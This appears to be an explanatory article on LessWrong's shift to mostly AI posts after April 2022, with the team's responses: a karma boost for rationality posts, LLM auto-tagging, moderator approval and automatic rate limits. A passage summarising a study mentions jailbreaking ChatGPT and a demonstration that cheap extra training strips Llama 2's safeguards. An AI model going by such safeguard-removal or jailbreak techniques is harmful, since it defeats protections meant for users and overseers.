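# LessWrong's shift to mostly AI content since 2022, and the debate over what the site is for

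## LessWrong before 2022, and the rise in AI posts that began that April

LessWrong is an online forum and community about human reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and artificial intelligence researcher, founded it in early 2009, and the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs it today. Members call a way of reasoning more rational if it tends to produce true beliefs and good decisions more often, a definition the site's staff give in their guide for new users. Members apply that standard to almost anything, from economics to nutrition. In 2022, AI became by far the most common subject, and readers have argued since about whether the site lost something as a result.

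### Founding, decline and relaunch

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing in 2006. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the blog's theme as how people can come to see the world more accurately despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases. Yudkowsky's essays there, known as the Sequences, became the initial material for LessWrong, and regular users still expect newcomers to know their main ideas. The 2015 collected edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, contains about 400 posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, published it, according to the bibliography at the EA Forum.

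For Yudkowsky, AI was the reason to teach rationality. AI Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong* traces the project to a mailing list he created around 2001. Other people's reasoning there frustrated him, and his attempts to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence) failed. He withdrew to work on AI safety directly but made less progress than he wanted. So he turned to teaching the thinking skills he believed the research required, planning to return to the research once a self-sustaining culture could train new researchers.

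Yet he began by barring two AI topics from the new forum until the end of April 2009: the singularity (roughly, a runaway growth in machine intelligence) and artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Users called them "The Topics that Must Not be Named", as LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* recalls, and MIRI, then the Singularity Institute, became the institute that must not be named. According to *And Say No More Of It*, a later summary of the announcement, the reason was that Overcoming Bias had published too much about the singularity and too little about rationality in the preceding couple of months. The founder had therefore already made the complaint of 2022 when the site began.

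Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 pageviews a day, and then declined. The AI Alignment Forum history attributes the decline as much to success as to any other cause. A community had formed in person in the San Francisco Bay Area, MIRI had enough support for Yudkowsky to return to research, and well-known writers left for their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a post suited LessWrong. (According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Yudkowsky instead left to write fan fiction.) By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been, and some users declared the site dead. Vaniver, Anna Salamon and others began a revival effort in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over and relaunched the site on new code. LessWrong, which had depended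 on volunteers, now had full-time staff. Activity recovered and held steady.

In 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 it had received over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2 million from the Future Fund (backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX), and $760,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy. On LessWrong's welcome page, the staff describe themselves as "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good".

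They had also built a second site for the subject. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented it as a hub for technical alignment research and a way to help newcomers start doing that research. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The Alignment Forum is selective, but everything on it also appears on LessWrong. Shortly before the forum turned three, AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* put the total at about two thousand posts from several hundred researchers. That is an average of more than fifty a month, so LessWrong's readers had a steady supply of AI posts well before 2022, when AI's share of the site's posts rose.

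### How a post reaches a reader

Karma is the net score of upvotes and downvotes on a post, a comment or a user. Users with more karma have stronger votes. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, as of April 2024, an ordinary vote counts for one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, cast by clicking and holding, counts for one point from a new user, six at 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000 and sixteen at 500,000. Karma helps determine the order of Latest Posts, the main list on the frontpage, and so affects how long a post stays visible. A few dozen established members who like a subject can keep it in view.

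The other mechanism is tagging, with six broad labels, called core tags, that divide up the site: Rationality, AI, World Modeling (how some part of the world works), World Optimization (how to improve it), Practical (advice for everyday life) and Community. A post can carry several core tags, so counts by tag are imprecise. An essay on how to reason about AI, for example, may belong under both Rationality and AI.

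### The count of autumn 2022

Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, published the first figures on the shift in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), which charted the monthly number of posts under each core tag over about two years. During 2021, no core tag accounted for more than 30% of posts. In April 2022, the number of AI posts rose sharply while most other tags stayed at about the same level. By autumn, the frontpage was almost entirely AI posts much of the time.

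The chart covers every post with zero or more karma. Raemon added that the AI share would be even higher with a higher cut-off, which can only happen if AI posts reach that cut-off more often than other posts do. In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, suppose 40 are about AI, and half of those reach 30 karma but only a quarter of the others do. Counting only the posts that reach 30 karma would leave 20 AI posts and 15 others, raising the AI share from 40% to 57%. So the rise did not consist mainly of weak posts that voters ignored. The AI posts may have been better, or the members whose votes count most may have been especially interested in AI. In either case, a frontpage that depends on karma will show a larger share of AI posts than the raw count.

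The flat lines on the chart show that people kept posting about other subjects at about the same rate, though a visitor who saw one rationality post where there used to be four might reasonably conclude that they had stopped. If 150 posts a month are about other subjects and AI posts rise from 50 to 150, the other subjects fall from three quarters of the total to half without losing a single post. They then get fewer places on the frontpage, which has limited room, and drop off it sooner. Someone browsing by tag would have found as much about rationality in September 2022 as a year earlier, while someone who looked only at the frontpage would have found less. Monthly totals don't show whether the posts were as good or had the same authors. The team adjusted the frontpage over the following months, partly because it feared that the site would gradually put off people who wanted to write about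 other subjects.

A commenter under Raemon's post who had analysed six months of LessWrong posts put the share related to AI at about 25%, which is below even the 30% ceiling for 2021. The commenter did not explain the method, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The total may have been larger because it included downvoted posts, meetup notices and others that a count by core tag would miss. The commenter may also have identified AI posts by searching for certain words, which would miss posts that a moderator had tagged by hand. The choice of months is a less likely explanation, because six months back from early October 2022 is April, when the rise began, though the analysis may already have been some months old. Raemon's chart is better evidence of change, since it applies one rule to every month. But Raemon's text gives no percentage for 2022, and the phrase it uses, "massively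 dominating", can't reliably be turned into a number.

### Why April?

Raemon traces the rise first to two posts by Yudkowsky. "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" appeared in April and treated humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI as very slim. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, followed a little later. At about the same time, Google announced PaLM, a large language model (LLM, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT), and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In Raemon's account, many people concluded all at once that the danger was real, and wrote posts as they worked out what to think.

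The timing fits this explanation, but one commenter pointed out that those already working on alignment had expected rapid progress for years, and DALL-E 2 can hardly have shocked Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. This is a good objection to the idea that veterans suddenly changed their minds, but a much weaker one to the idea that the posts came from other people. Some evidence supports the second idea. Another commenter looked at a sample of recent AI posts and found that only about 15% of the people who wrote them were members of the Alignment Forum. Membership is a poor test of experience, though, because the same commenter knew several full-time safety researchers who were not members and so published everything on LessWrong.

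Raemon also credits recruitment for bringing in these authors. Programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs trainees with established alignment researchers, and Refine, an incubator for new researchers, had begun to produce people who worked on AI safety full time. Open Philanthropy and FTX were both looking for projects to fund. One undergraduate in the thread had published six posts on AI safety in six months, after one in the previous four years, and attributed the increase to funding and internships that had not existed before. The student wrote that the year's developments in AI had not dramatically changed their views, so this one case points to funding and jobs rather than AI news as the cause.

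New researchers also had a reason to publish on LessWrong. A commenter who had attended several effective altruism conferences in late February and March 2022 reported that people there were usually advised to take AI-specific material to LessWrong. The commenter first thought the spike in posts had begun in March, before "Death With Dignity", but then said they had misread the chart and the spike came after it. Others mentioned that newcomers were encouraged to post on the site to get noticed and find a job or a team. That incentive would produce many posts from people early in their careers, which is roughly what one alignment researcher in the thread described seeing.

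Ben Pace of the LessWrong team flatly denied a further suggestion, that MIRI had dropped its secrecy and begun to write in public. Pace thought MIRI was still keeping its secrets, and that its staff wrote more because their other work had become less promising.

Most plausibly, Yudkowsky's posts and the new models started the rise in April, and recruitment and money sustained it. A shock alone should fade within weeks, but Raemon was describing a flood that had lasted about half a year. The chart counts posts rather than authors, so testing this explanation properly would require a breakdown by account age or by whether the author had a grant.

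ChatGPT did not start the rise in AI posts, although that is a popular explanation. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, about seven months after the rise began and some weeks after Raemon wrote about it. AI posts already dominated the frontpage before most of the public had used a chatbot, though ChatGPT did help bring the new users who arrived in 2023.

### What changed in AI posts after ChatGPT

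ChatGPT seems to have changed which AI topics people wrote about. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study that David Harket posted to LessWrong, covers posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. It collected 901 posts by 454 authors and analyzed 884 of the posts. Because all of them are about AI, the study doesn't show how much of the site was about AI.

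The researchers first read a small selection of posts closely and identified two ways of talking about risk. In what they call abstract risk, the danger comes from the AI itself, usually a future superintelligence, and the argument is philosophical. The standard example is a machine that converts the world into paperclips. Tangible risk comes from people misusing existing systems, for example to write malware or build a bomb, and the argument rests on demonstrations. One such post showed that less than $200 of extra training could remove the safeguards from Meta's model Llama 2.

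To sort the rest by computer, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each type and measured how close in meaning each post was to them. A post's score for a type was 70% its similarity to the nearest sentence and 30% its average similarity to all 32, and the post was assigned to the type with the higher score. In a check of 40 posts, the program matched the researchers' agreed label on 34 (85%). The human coders agreed with one another about 80% of the time, so people also have trouble telling the types apart.

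After ChatGPT's release, the share of posts labeled tangible rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. The researchers think this overstates the change and prefer a stricter measure that excludes posts that were hard for the program to classify, leaving about 55% of the total. By that measure, posts shifted in the same direction by 0.41 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect. The shift after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 was 0.29 standard deviations, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers tightened the filter further.

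The method is biased towards this result. One of its example sentences for tangible risk is about jailbreaking ChatGPT, meaning tricking it past its safety rules. No post could mention ChatGPT by name before it existed, and many did afterwards, so later posts would score as more tangible even if the writers' concerns hadn't changed. The weight the method gives to the single nearest sentence makes this worse. The direction of the shift is believable, since people had a new system to experiment on, but its size may well be inflated.

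The study's other main claim is that mostly the same authors engaged in both kinds of talk. It reports that, without a strict filter, 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds. That is hard to reconcile with the study's own totals. Fewer than two fifths of the 884 posts, at most about 350, were labeled tangible, so unless co-authorship was very common, no more than about 350 of the 454 authors (77%) could have written one.

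## Autumn 2022 to January 2023: whether to separate AI posts, and how the frontpage was changed

Raemon was not sure that the increase in AI posts was a problem. Raemon wrote in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that if AI is the most important problem in the world, maybe it is fine for many people to work on it. But the change worried Raemon and Ruby, another member of the LessWrong team, and even people deeply involved in alignment research had written in to say that something about it felt bad.

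One concern was that the site would lose its variety. LessWrong had always attracted a fairly diverse group of people interested in a fairly wide range of subjects, and Raemon believed that something good came of this, though it was hard to say exactly what. People with other things to contribute might see a frontpage full of AI and leave. Raemon did not expect this to happen immediately, which makes the claim hard to check. The steady monthly counts for other subjects in 2022 are equally consistent with the concern being unfounded and with the damage not having begun yet.

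The other reason was that AI research needs rationality. Alignment involves hard philosophical problems, and some AI topics raise political questions that people struggle to think about clearly. Raemon thought the community's advantage in alignment came from its culture of careful reasoning, and acknowledged that one prominent AI researcher disagreed. If Raemon was right, a site that covered only AI would eventually produce worse work on AI. This is a good argument for teaching AI writers to reason well, but a weaker one for a mixed frontpage, since a newcomer could read the Sequences first and then only AI posts.

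Raemon also did not want more rationality posts of just any kind, since many seemed ungrounded and written for the pleasure of feeling insightful. Raemon thought the most useful ones came from people who had done something difficult and could explain how they had thought about it. Those people were increasingly working on AI, and changing the frontpage could not do much about that.

### What readers objected to

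The post drew well over a hundred comments. Because the commenters were self-selected, the thread is a better guide to the kinds of complaints readers had than to how common each one was.

One reader had almost stopped reading AI posts, and visited less often, because it was hard to tell which ones contained new ideas. Most posts did not cite earlier work, so when an idea looked familiar, the reader could not tell whether the author was adding to it, explaining it better, or unknowingly reinventing it. The reader suggested a norm that AI posts should cite what they build on and state what is new. The norm would help AI researchers as much as other readers, and would not require moving any posts.

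Others found the posts distressing. A non-technical reader in a rural area said that AI discussion triggered severe anxiety. The reader had hidden everything tagged AI but was still close to blocking the whole site, because untagged posts and passing references got through. When someone replied that the reader could probably contribute to the field, the reader answered that this seemed to mean risking the family's livelihood to be anxious all the time. For such readers, even half as many AI posts on the frontpage might still be too many.

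The best evidence for Raemon's first worry came from a commenter who felt "skittish" about posting on subjects other than AI after seeing so few people do it. Another thought that the semi-professional tone of the AI posts discouraged playful and exploratory writing. If many people held back for these reasons, which post counts can't show, the decline could reinforce itself, since each person who didn't post would leave others with fewer examples.

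Some readers had the opposite complaint. One, a member since the beginning, came almost entirely for the AI discussion. Another found it annoying to scroll past non-AI posts and did not want the site's AI flavour suppressed. This reader had no access to the Alignment Forum and valued LessWrong because a wider range of people discussed AI safety there. A third read LessWrong daily for AI and called the other posts a distracting temptation.

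A few commenters questioned whether alignment researchers needed the Sequences at all. One, who worked on reducing AI risk and had not read most of them, guessed that telling every alignment researcher to do so was harmful on balance. This commenter argued that people in the field overrate the essays because the field selects for people who liked them, and cited their own case and a few talented friends with mixed feelings about rationalist writing. Another commenter replied that it is hard to say who is contributing anything, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, and that until then readers of the Sequences were more likely to judge progress well, though this last claim assumes the benefit in dispute. A third more sensibly proposed surveying researchers, and suspected that machine learning engineers needed the essays less than people doing conceptual work.

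A long-time member went further and called the Sequences "tragically flawed". The member said Yudkowsky had written them believing that the brain is a collection of specialised parts produced by evolution, whereas the success of deep learning supports the rival view that simple, general learning methods produce most of the brain's abilities. When pressed to name a passage that was wrong, the member pointed to essays on the fragility of human values and the range of possible minds, but said the Sequences still worked as rationalist self-help. The criticism therefore applies more to Yudkowsky's case for AI risk than to his advice on reasoning, which Raemon's argument relied on. Raemon also thought the Sequences were out of date, but because they answered mistakes people had been making twenty years earlier and people now make new ones.

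### Why the team kept AI posts on the site

Because readers wanted such different things, many commenters asked for separate sections. The most frustrated of them had first set a penalty on AI posts, then raised it to the maximum, then hidden the tag, and was now adding the AI tag to other people's posts so that the filter would hide them. This reader asked why the posts should share one stream when some people came for AI and others wanted to avoid it.

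The reply was that even with subforums, the team would still have to decide what visitors to the main page should see. That is true, but the site could ask visitors to choose, as several people suggested. A commenter raised a better objection, predicting that readers would use separate sections and say they liked them, but that the site would still lose some of the richness of doing several things in one place. Satisfaction surveys would not detect that kind of loss.

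Raemon had already heard the suggestion to put all AI posts on the Alignment Forum, and objected that this would defeat the site's purpose. It was meant to be a selection of especially good work, which researchers could link to professionally without having to explain the odder subjects on LessWrong. Raemon also argued that AI was one of the subjects behind LessWrong's interest in rationality, since one way to study reasoning is to ask how to build an optimally rational mind from scratch. Raemon's last argument was that moving the posts would not change what people on LessWrong were thinking about. This argument is weak, because the complaint was about what readers saw, which moving the posts could change.

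A more modest proposal was to let more people post on the Alignment Forum. Its supporter had found that most people who had recently posted about AI were not members, and concluded that the forum's high bar for membership was leading them to post on LessWrong instead. Another commenter replied that wider membership might help those writers professionally but wouldn't reduce the number of AI posts on LessWrong, because Alignment Forum posts are copied there.

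One commenter's plan dealt with cross-posting. Anyone would be able to post on the Alignment Forum, the automatic copying to LessWrong would stop, and the team would encourage AI writers to use the Alignment Forum instead. LessWrong would be for rationality, the Alignment Forum for AI and the EA Forum for effective altruism, with voluntary cross-posts between them. The plan depended on writers moving, and the commenter admitted that people used to posting on LessWrong might be hard to persuade. Another reader, interested mainly in progress and self-improvement, feared missing relevant AI posts once they were on another site. The plan also conflicts with Raemon's second argument, that AI researchers benefit from a culture of rationality, because it would move them to a site without one.

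### Bringing older essays forward

The team instead tried to make rationality more visible without relying on new posts. Newcomers had needed several clicks to start reading *Rationality: A-Z*, and then faced the whole collection. The team redesigned the library page so that readers could see which posts they had missed, and made Sequences Highlights, a collection short enough to read in a weekend. It also rewrote the About page to explain what LessWrong was for and why it had so much about AI.

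A new "spotlight" on the frontpage rotated automatically through the best series of posts from the site's history. The team had tried something similar in 2017 but kept forgetting to change the selection. Random recommendations from the archives now came only from posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling. Raemon was not sure this restriction should be permanent but thought it was a useful counterweight.

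The team also asked a writer named Duncan to turn the PDF handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, into a series of posts published over a month. Raemon called this an "emergency injection of rationality". It was the only remedy on the list that put new posts in the main stream, though the material already existed. Commissioning more would have been fairly expensive.

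One commenter thought the changes were far too small. Writing takes a lot of time, the commenter argued, so the team would have to offer people more in return. The site's free proofreading service had been one of this commenter's main reasons for posting. Another commenter praised the changes as so subtle that they had not seemed deliberate but, when asked whether they had worked, said they probably hadn't had a big effect, at least in that one case. The changes could teach newcomers what LessWrong valued, but these comments, though only two, suggest that they gave experienced members little reason to write another essay on reasoning.

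### Ten extra points for rationality

On 28 January 2023, Ruby announced in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* that Latest Posts would by default rank posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling as though they had 10 extra karma. The change applied only to users who had never adjusted their tag filters, and they could turn it off.

For example, the site treated a rationality post with 15 karma as if it had 25, so it ranked above an AI post with 20 karma published at the same time, but below one with 40. Posts also lose rank as they age, so the rationality post could rank above the 40-karma post if that one were older. The boost was roughly equal to one extra strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma.

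A fixed bonus matters most to posts with little karma. Ten points triple the score of a post with 5 karma but add only 5% to one with 200. Multiplying karma by five thirds instead would still have raised the 15-karma post to 25, but it would have raised a 150-karma essay to 250 rather than 160. AI's share was even larger among high-karma posts, so the bonus helped least where competition from AI was strongest. It could keep a new essay on reasoning visible for longer at first, but it could not keep a very good one near the top for long.

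Readers had discussed this choice in the autumn, when the filters still added or subtracted fixed amounts. One pointed out that a very large bonus spoils the order of the posts it promotes. If two AI posts with 20 and 200 karma each get a bonus of 1,000, their scores become 1,020 and 1,200, so the better-liked post loses nearly all its advantage and age largely decides the order. If both scores are multiplied by 100 instead, one is still ten times the other. Another reader noticed that multipliers push posts with negative karma further down, so someone who had strongly promoted a subject would be the least likely to see such posts about it. Someone replied that this could be fixed by not applying multipliers to negative scores.

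By January the filters used multiplication to lower a post's karma and addition to raise it. "Reduced" halved the karma, "Promoted" added 25 points, and "Hidden" removed the post from the list. Users could also enter their own number. The site multiplied karma by numbers below 1 and added numbers above 1, so a user who entered 2 to double the karma of AI posts would have given each one only two extra points. Ruby would have preferred multiplication in both directions, but the system had developed this way for historical reasons and the team had better uses for its time than changing it.

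The filters depended on accurate tags. Moderators often took hours to tag a new post, and until then it appeared even for people who had hidden its subject. In the autumn, a commenter suggested that software could do the tagging and was told that it might work but would take a lot of developer time. The January announcement included such a system, built by jimrandomh. An LLM applied the core tags soon after publication, through an account called TagWrong. Extending it to narrower tags was harder because, when an old post in the training data lacked a tag, it was unclear whether someone had decided the tag did not apply or nobody had considered it. The new system should have helped the reader who was tagging posts by hand, but it could do less for the one upset by passing mentions of AI, since a post can mention AI without being about it.

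### A signal of what the site was for

Ruby did not present the boost as an attempt to reduce the number of AI posts. Ruby thought much of the "deluge" was valuable progress on alignment and that it was good for LessWrong to host it. But Ruby saw the site's core mission as "perfecting the Art of Human Rationality" and helping people work out answers to difficult problems, above all those that mattered most to the world. AI was one of those problems, but it did not define the site, and Ruby hoped LessWrong would have paid attention to a different problem if that had been the most important one. Ruby also expected successful alignment solutions to come from people who had studied broadly, but admitted that others might be better qualified to judge.

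Readers who emphasise the first half of this definition can conclude from a frontpage full of AI posts that LessWrong has abandoned its mission, though the same page can look like success to those who emphasise the second half. Ruby called the boost a signal and a reminder of the site's values, which helps explain why it was so small.

In a comment on the announcement, a reader argued that karma boosts would not be enough in the long run, because interest in alignment would keep growing until it drowned out everything else. The reader thought the only clean solution was to let everyone post on the Alignment Forum and encourage AI writers to move there. Ruby agreed that boosts would not be enough, but wrote that the team had discussed opening the Alignment Forum and it did not yet seem like the right strategy. Ruby thought a small indication through the tag defaults was better than nothing.

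### What became of the defaults

The boost was still in place more than a year later. The April 2024 announcement *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* explains that the team had introduced it "when it seemed like AI content was going to eat everything". By then the team was more concerned that the frontpage showed almost only recent posts, and it began testing a commercial recommendation system that chose posts from the whole archive.

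*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes how the result became the standard frontpage for those users in June 2024. Half of the list still came from the Latest ranking, including the ten-point boost for Rationality and World Modeling. The other half came from the recommendation system, based on what each person had read and voted on. The team required half of those recommendations to be more than a year old, because early versions favoured recent posts with clickbait titles. AI made up a smaller share of posts before April 2022, so this requirement may have done more to vary the frontpage than the boost did, although the system would probably still recommend more AI posts to readers who mostly clicked on them.

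The tabs and filters were still there in 2026. A copy of the homepage from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *LessWrong*, has tabs for Recent, Enriched and Recommended posts, a "Customize" option, a link to the Sequence Highlights and a spotlight on an old series by Yudkowsky. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a newcomer hoped to discuss something other than AI research. Another user, who had turned AI "pretty heavily down", told them that the filters were behind a gear icon beside the tabs. It is less certain whether someone who never opens the menu still gets the ten-point boost, because the copied homepage does not include the default values and the June 2024 announcement mentions the boost without giving its size.

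## 2023 to early 2024: new users, moderator approval and rate limits

The ten-point boost affected which posts readers saw first but not who was writing, which became the team's main worry in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had been public since November, OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and at the end of March *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. People newly curious about AI or alarmed by it found LessWrong through search engines and links in the press.

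The team responded in early April with *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. It wrote that many of the new users seemed to have come to discuss AI rather than because they accepted any particular standards of reasoning. The team had noticed this for a few years but thought it had become much more extreme in the previous few months.

In a comment on the announcement, a team member said it was prompted by a rise in signups and a drop in the quality of new submissions, which had led this moderator to downvote many more posts than before. Traffic had doubled in a year, according to Google Analytics. That figure is solid, but it counts visits, and most visitors never write anything. The claim about quality matters more, and it rests on the impressions of moderators, though they had read the submissions. Ruby offered a plausible reason for the decline. When LessWrong was obscure, people usually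 found it through related blogs or AI research, so they were likely to suit the site. People who arrived from a news story were less likely to.

The staff debated whether such figures would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year, and much of what they built was meant to prepare for a larger influx. By the summer, Raemon reported that the April spike had subsided.

### Approval before publication

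The announcement included two immediate changes. Users would need a minimum karma of somewhere between 1 and 10 to vote, and a new user's comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. The voting rule also gave the frontpage some protection, since newcomers interested only in AI could otherwise have voted AI posts up the list before writing anything themselves.

The team justified a barrier by comparing LessWrong to a university, which has undergraduates who are still learning and professors who do original research, but doesn't admit everyone. A moderator added that a first post was something like an admissions essay. It should make its main point clear in about three sentences, and fiction and long manifestos were more likely to be rejected.

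Until then, moderators had usually approved anything reasonably well written or earnest, and downvoted it if they thought it was bad. Ruby now wanted a somewhat higher bar and argued that the bar should depend on how many people were arriving. Moderators sometimes accept bad submissions and reject good ones. If they wrongly accept one submission in ten, they let in two bad ones a week when 20 arrive, and 20 when 200 arrive. As more newcomers arrive, a site may have to become less generous and turn away some good writers.

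First posts about AI got stricter treatment because there were so many of them. The moderator recommended about 16 hours of background reading, then about four hours of serious thought about one unanswered question, before writing a post. The moderator was content to lose people with confused views who wouldn't put in those 20 hours. One common failing was to propose an AI that does nothing, which is safe but doesn't stop anyone else from building one that does something. Another was to dismiss the whole danger without engaging with the arguments that it is real. After the *TIME* article, a number of people came to tell LessWrong's users that they were a doomsday cult. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first impression but that repeating it no longer contributed anything new.

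Raemon had argued the previous autumn that good work on AI depends on careful reasoning. These requirements applied that argument more directly than the boost had, because someone writing about AI could ignore a rationality post on the frontpage but needed a moderator's approval to publish a first post.

One user, an academic, found this hypocritical. The user thought LessWrong's members resented academia for ignoring people without degrees or publications, yet were now turning newcomers away for not knowing LessWrong's own canon. That canon was long, scattered and partly outdated, and newcomers might know relevant things that the regulars did not. A moderator replied that explaining the basics is practical only while newcomers are few, and that the site could not let half its posts ignore everything the community had already worked out. This is a good argument for having some barrier, but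 not necessarily for using the Sequences as that barrier. The team was more flexible on that point than the announcement suggested. Ruby wanted to be able to refuse work containing mistakes that the essays would have prevented, but did not want to require newcomers to read all of them.

Readers disagreed about how stricter filtering would affect discussion. One said a much higher bar would lead them to comment more, because they found explaining ideas from the Sequences to strangers dull. Another pointed out that most posts already received almost no comments and feared that stricter filtering would reduce discussion further.

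### The public reject pile and the New User's Guide

Approval in advance let a few people suppress criticism without other users knowing. About a month after the announcement, Ruby addressed this in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which introduced a public list of rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason for each. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could message the team, raise it in the monthly open thread or write a post about moderation, though Ruby did not promise to change decisions in response.

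The moderators chose from a set of standard rejection reasons, and the writer received a longer explanation of each one chosen. One reason was "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", and others covered muddled reasoning, unclear introductions and failure to address earlier discussion. Ruby argued that newcomers should now be less afraid to submit, because the worst outcome was feedback from the team rather than many downvotes from strangers. At least one new user agreed, saying that the downvotes on their first posts were jarring and that they would have preferred a clear rejection.

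A reader who looked through the list came away with more respect for the moderators. The list included an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and a report of hearing voices at night. But the reader also found beginners' questions and mediocre stories about AI that would have been fine once a month but were too much every day. For submissions like these, the moderators were considering how many similar posts the site could take as well as how good each one was, so they might have accepted the same post a year earlier. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025), a member of that site's team raised the possibility of adopting the rejection feature there.

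LessWrong's New User's Guide, which Ruby wrote in May 2023, explained in advance what was expected of newcomers. Ruby introduced LessWrong as a site about rationality and only later turned to AI, warning that people who came for AI still needed to know about the rationality focus. Ruby compared the Sequences to the calculus that people at a mathematics conference take for granted. The guide sets a particularly high standard for newcomers writing about AI, although Ruby also wrote that in many ways the bar was not that high and advised people not to worry too much.

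After approving a user's first submission, moderators monitored the next few. If someone later seemed to be making the site worse, moderators could warn them, limit how often they posted, or ban them temporarily or permanently.

### From manual to automatic rate limits

Moderators had begun setting rate limits by hand some months before April 2023. They rarely used even short bans, which they considered a serious step, so they had few ways to deal with people whose comments were merely poor. Raemon explained that during the influx, the team reviewed newer users whose last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma each. If the comments seemed too weak, the team limited the user to one comment a day. They held comments about AI to a higher standard.

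Raemon admitted that the team had introduced these limits badly and had not said when they might end. One limited user protested that the site would treat a brand-new account better. *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong* records another case, in which a moderator reread a limited user's comments, found them mostly fine and removed the limit. The moderator regretted relying on rough heuristics when most commenters deserved a thorough evaluation, but thought the alternatives were bad in other ways.

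Automatic rate limits were meant to save labour and make the rules visible. Reviewing new and downvoted users took about 20 minutes a day and was emotionally exhausting. Raemon announced the limits on 23 June 2023 in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. When a reader asked whether something recent had prompted them, Raemon replied that the idea was about eight months old and so preceded the April spike, though the spike made it seem more pressing. The idea therefore dates from around autumn 2022, when AI posts already dominated the frontpage, so it did not predate the shift to AI.

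The team has since adjusted the rules, and these are from the list that Raemon marked as current on 25 January 2025. The first limits depend on total karma, meaning all the karma a user has ever received. Below 5, a user can write three comments a day and two posts a week. At -1 or lower, the limit is one comment a day and one post a fortnight. Raemon compared the second rule to a spam filter, which sometimes catches the wrong person but does little harm.

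The other main measure is recent karma, the net karma from other people's votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments. Most of these limits also require a minimum number of different downvoters, so that one person or a small group can't get a user rate-limited.

| Karma on recent posts and comments | Other conditions | Comment limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Total karma under 2,000 | 3 a day |
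| -1 or less | At least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| -5 or less | At least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| -15 or less | At least 4 downvoters; total karma 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| -30 or less, counting only the past month | At least 5 downvoters; total karma -1 or less | 1 a week |

Similar rules limit posts, from one a week at -15 recent karma to one every four weeks at -60. A single post that does badly enough can also trigger a limit.

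Suppose 18 of a user's last 20 comments have 2 karma each, for a total of 36, and the other two have a combined -37, so the user's recent karma is -1. If at least three people have downvoted the user's recent comments, the user can write only one comment an hour. A user with less than 2,000 total karma is also limited to three comments a day. Three members with 10,000 karma could bring the two comments down to -37, because their strong votes count for nine points each and strongly downvoting both comments would take off 54 points.

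The user can't wait for the limit to expire, because only new posts and comments push old ones out of the last 20. Replacing all 20 takes 20 days at one comment a day and 60 days at one every three days. It would take 20 weeks at one a week, which is why the harshest comment limit counts only the past month.

Raemon later added a note that narrowed the escalating limits to users with negative total karma. The team had no measure of downvotes good enough to avoid limiting the wrong people, and wanted the limits to apply only where a moderator would otherwise have considered a temporary ban. The list requires negative total karma only for the harshest limits. If the note also covers the hourly limit, the established member in the example above would not be subject to it.

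### Objections to the limits

A user called bhauth, whom the system had limited, responded with sarcastic tips for commenters. The first was never to reply to a foolish comment on one's own post, because the commenter can trigger a limit by strongly downvoting a few of the replies. The requirement for several downvoters should have prevented this, but Raemon conceded that it worked poorly, because people who write more collect more downvoters even when most of their comments do well. An active user may already have enough downvoters, and a single strong downvote can then push their recent karma below the threshold. Raemon thought the system probably shouldn't have been limiting bhauth.

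Raemon suggested a separate button to say someone should comment less, so that the site could count those votes instead of ordinary downvotes. bhauth thought people would not use the button objectively or look through the person's history before voting, and preferred to count back through a fixed number of votes rather than comments and give strong votes less weight.

Another tip was about comments that nobody votes on, which add nothing to recent karma but push older, upvoted comments out of the last 20, leaving less to offset a few downvotes. Someone who answers twenty technical questions in an obscure thread may end up worse off than someone who stays silent. Raemon partly intended this, having argued in April that every comment takes some of readers' attention, worth perhaps a fifth of a karma point, so 100 comments with a total of 10 karma and no downvotes would probably be a net negative.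 But people already under a limit can also write bland comments until their downvoted ones drop out of the count. Raemon had noticed this loophole and planned to deal with it only if people exploited it.

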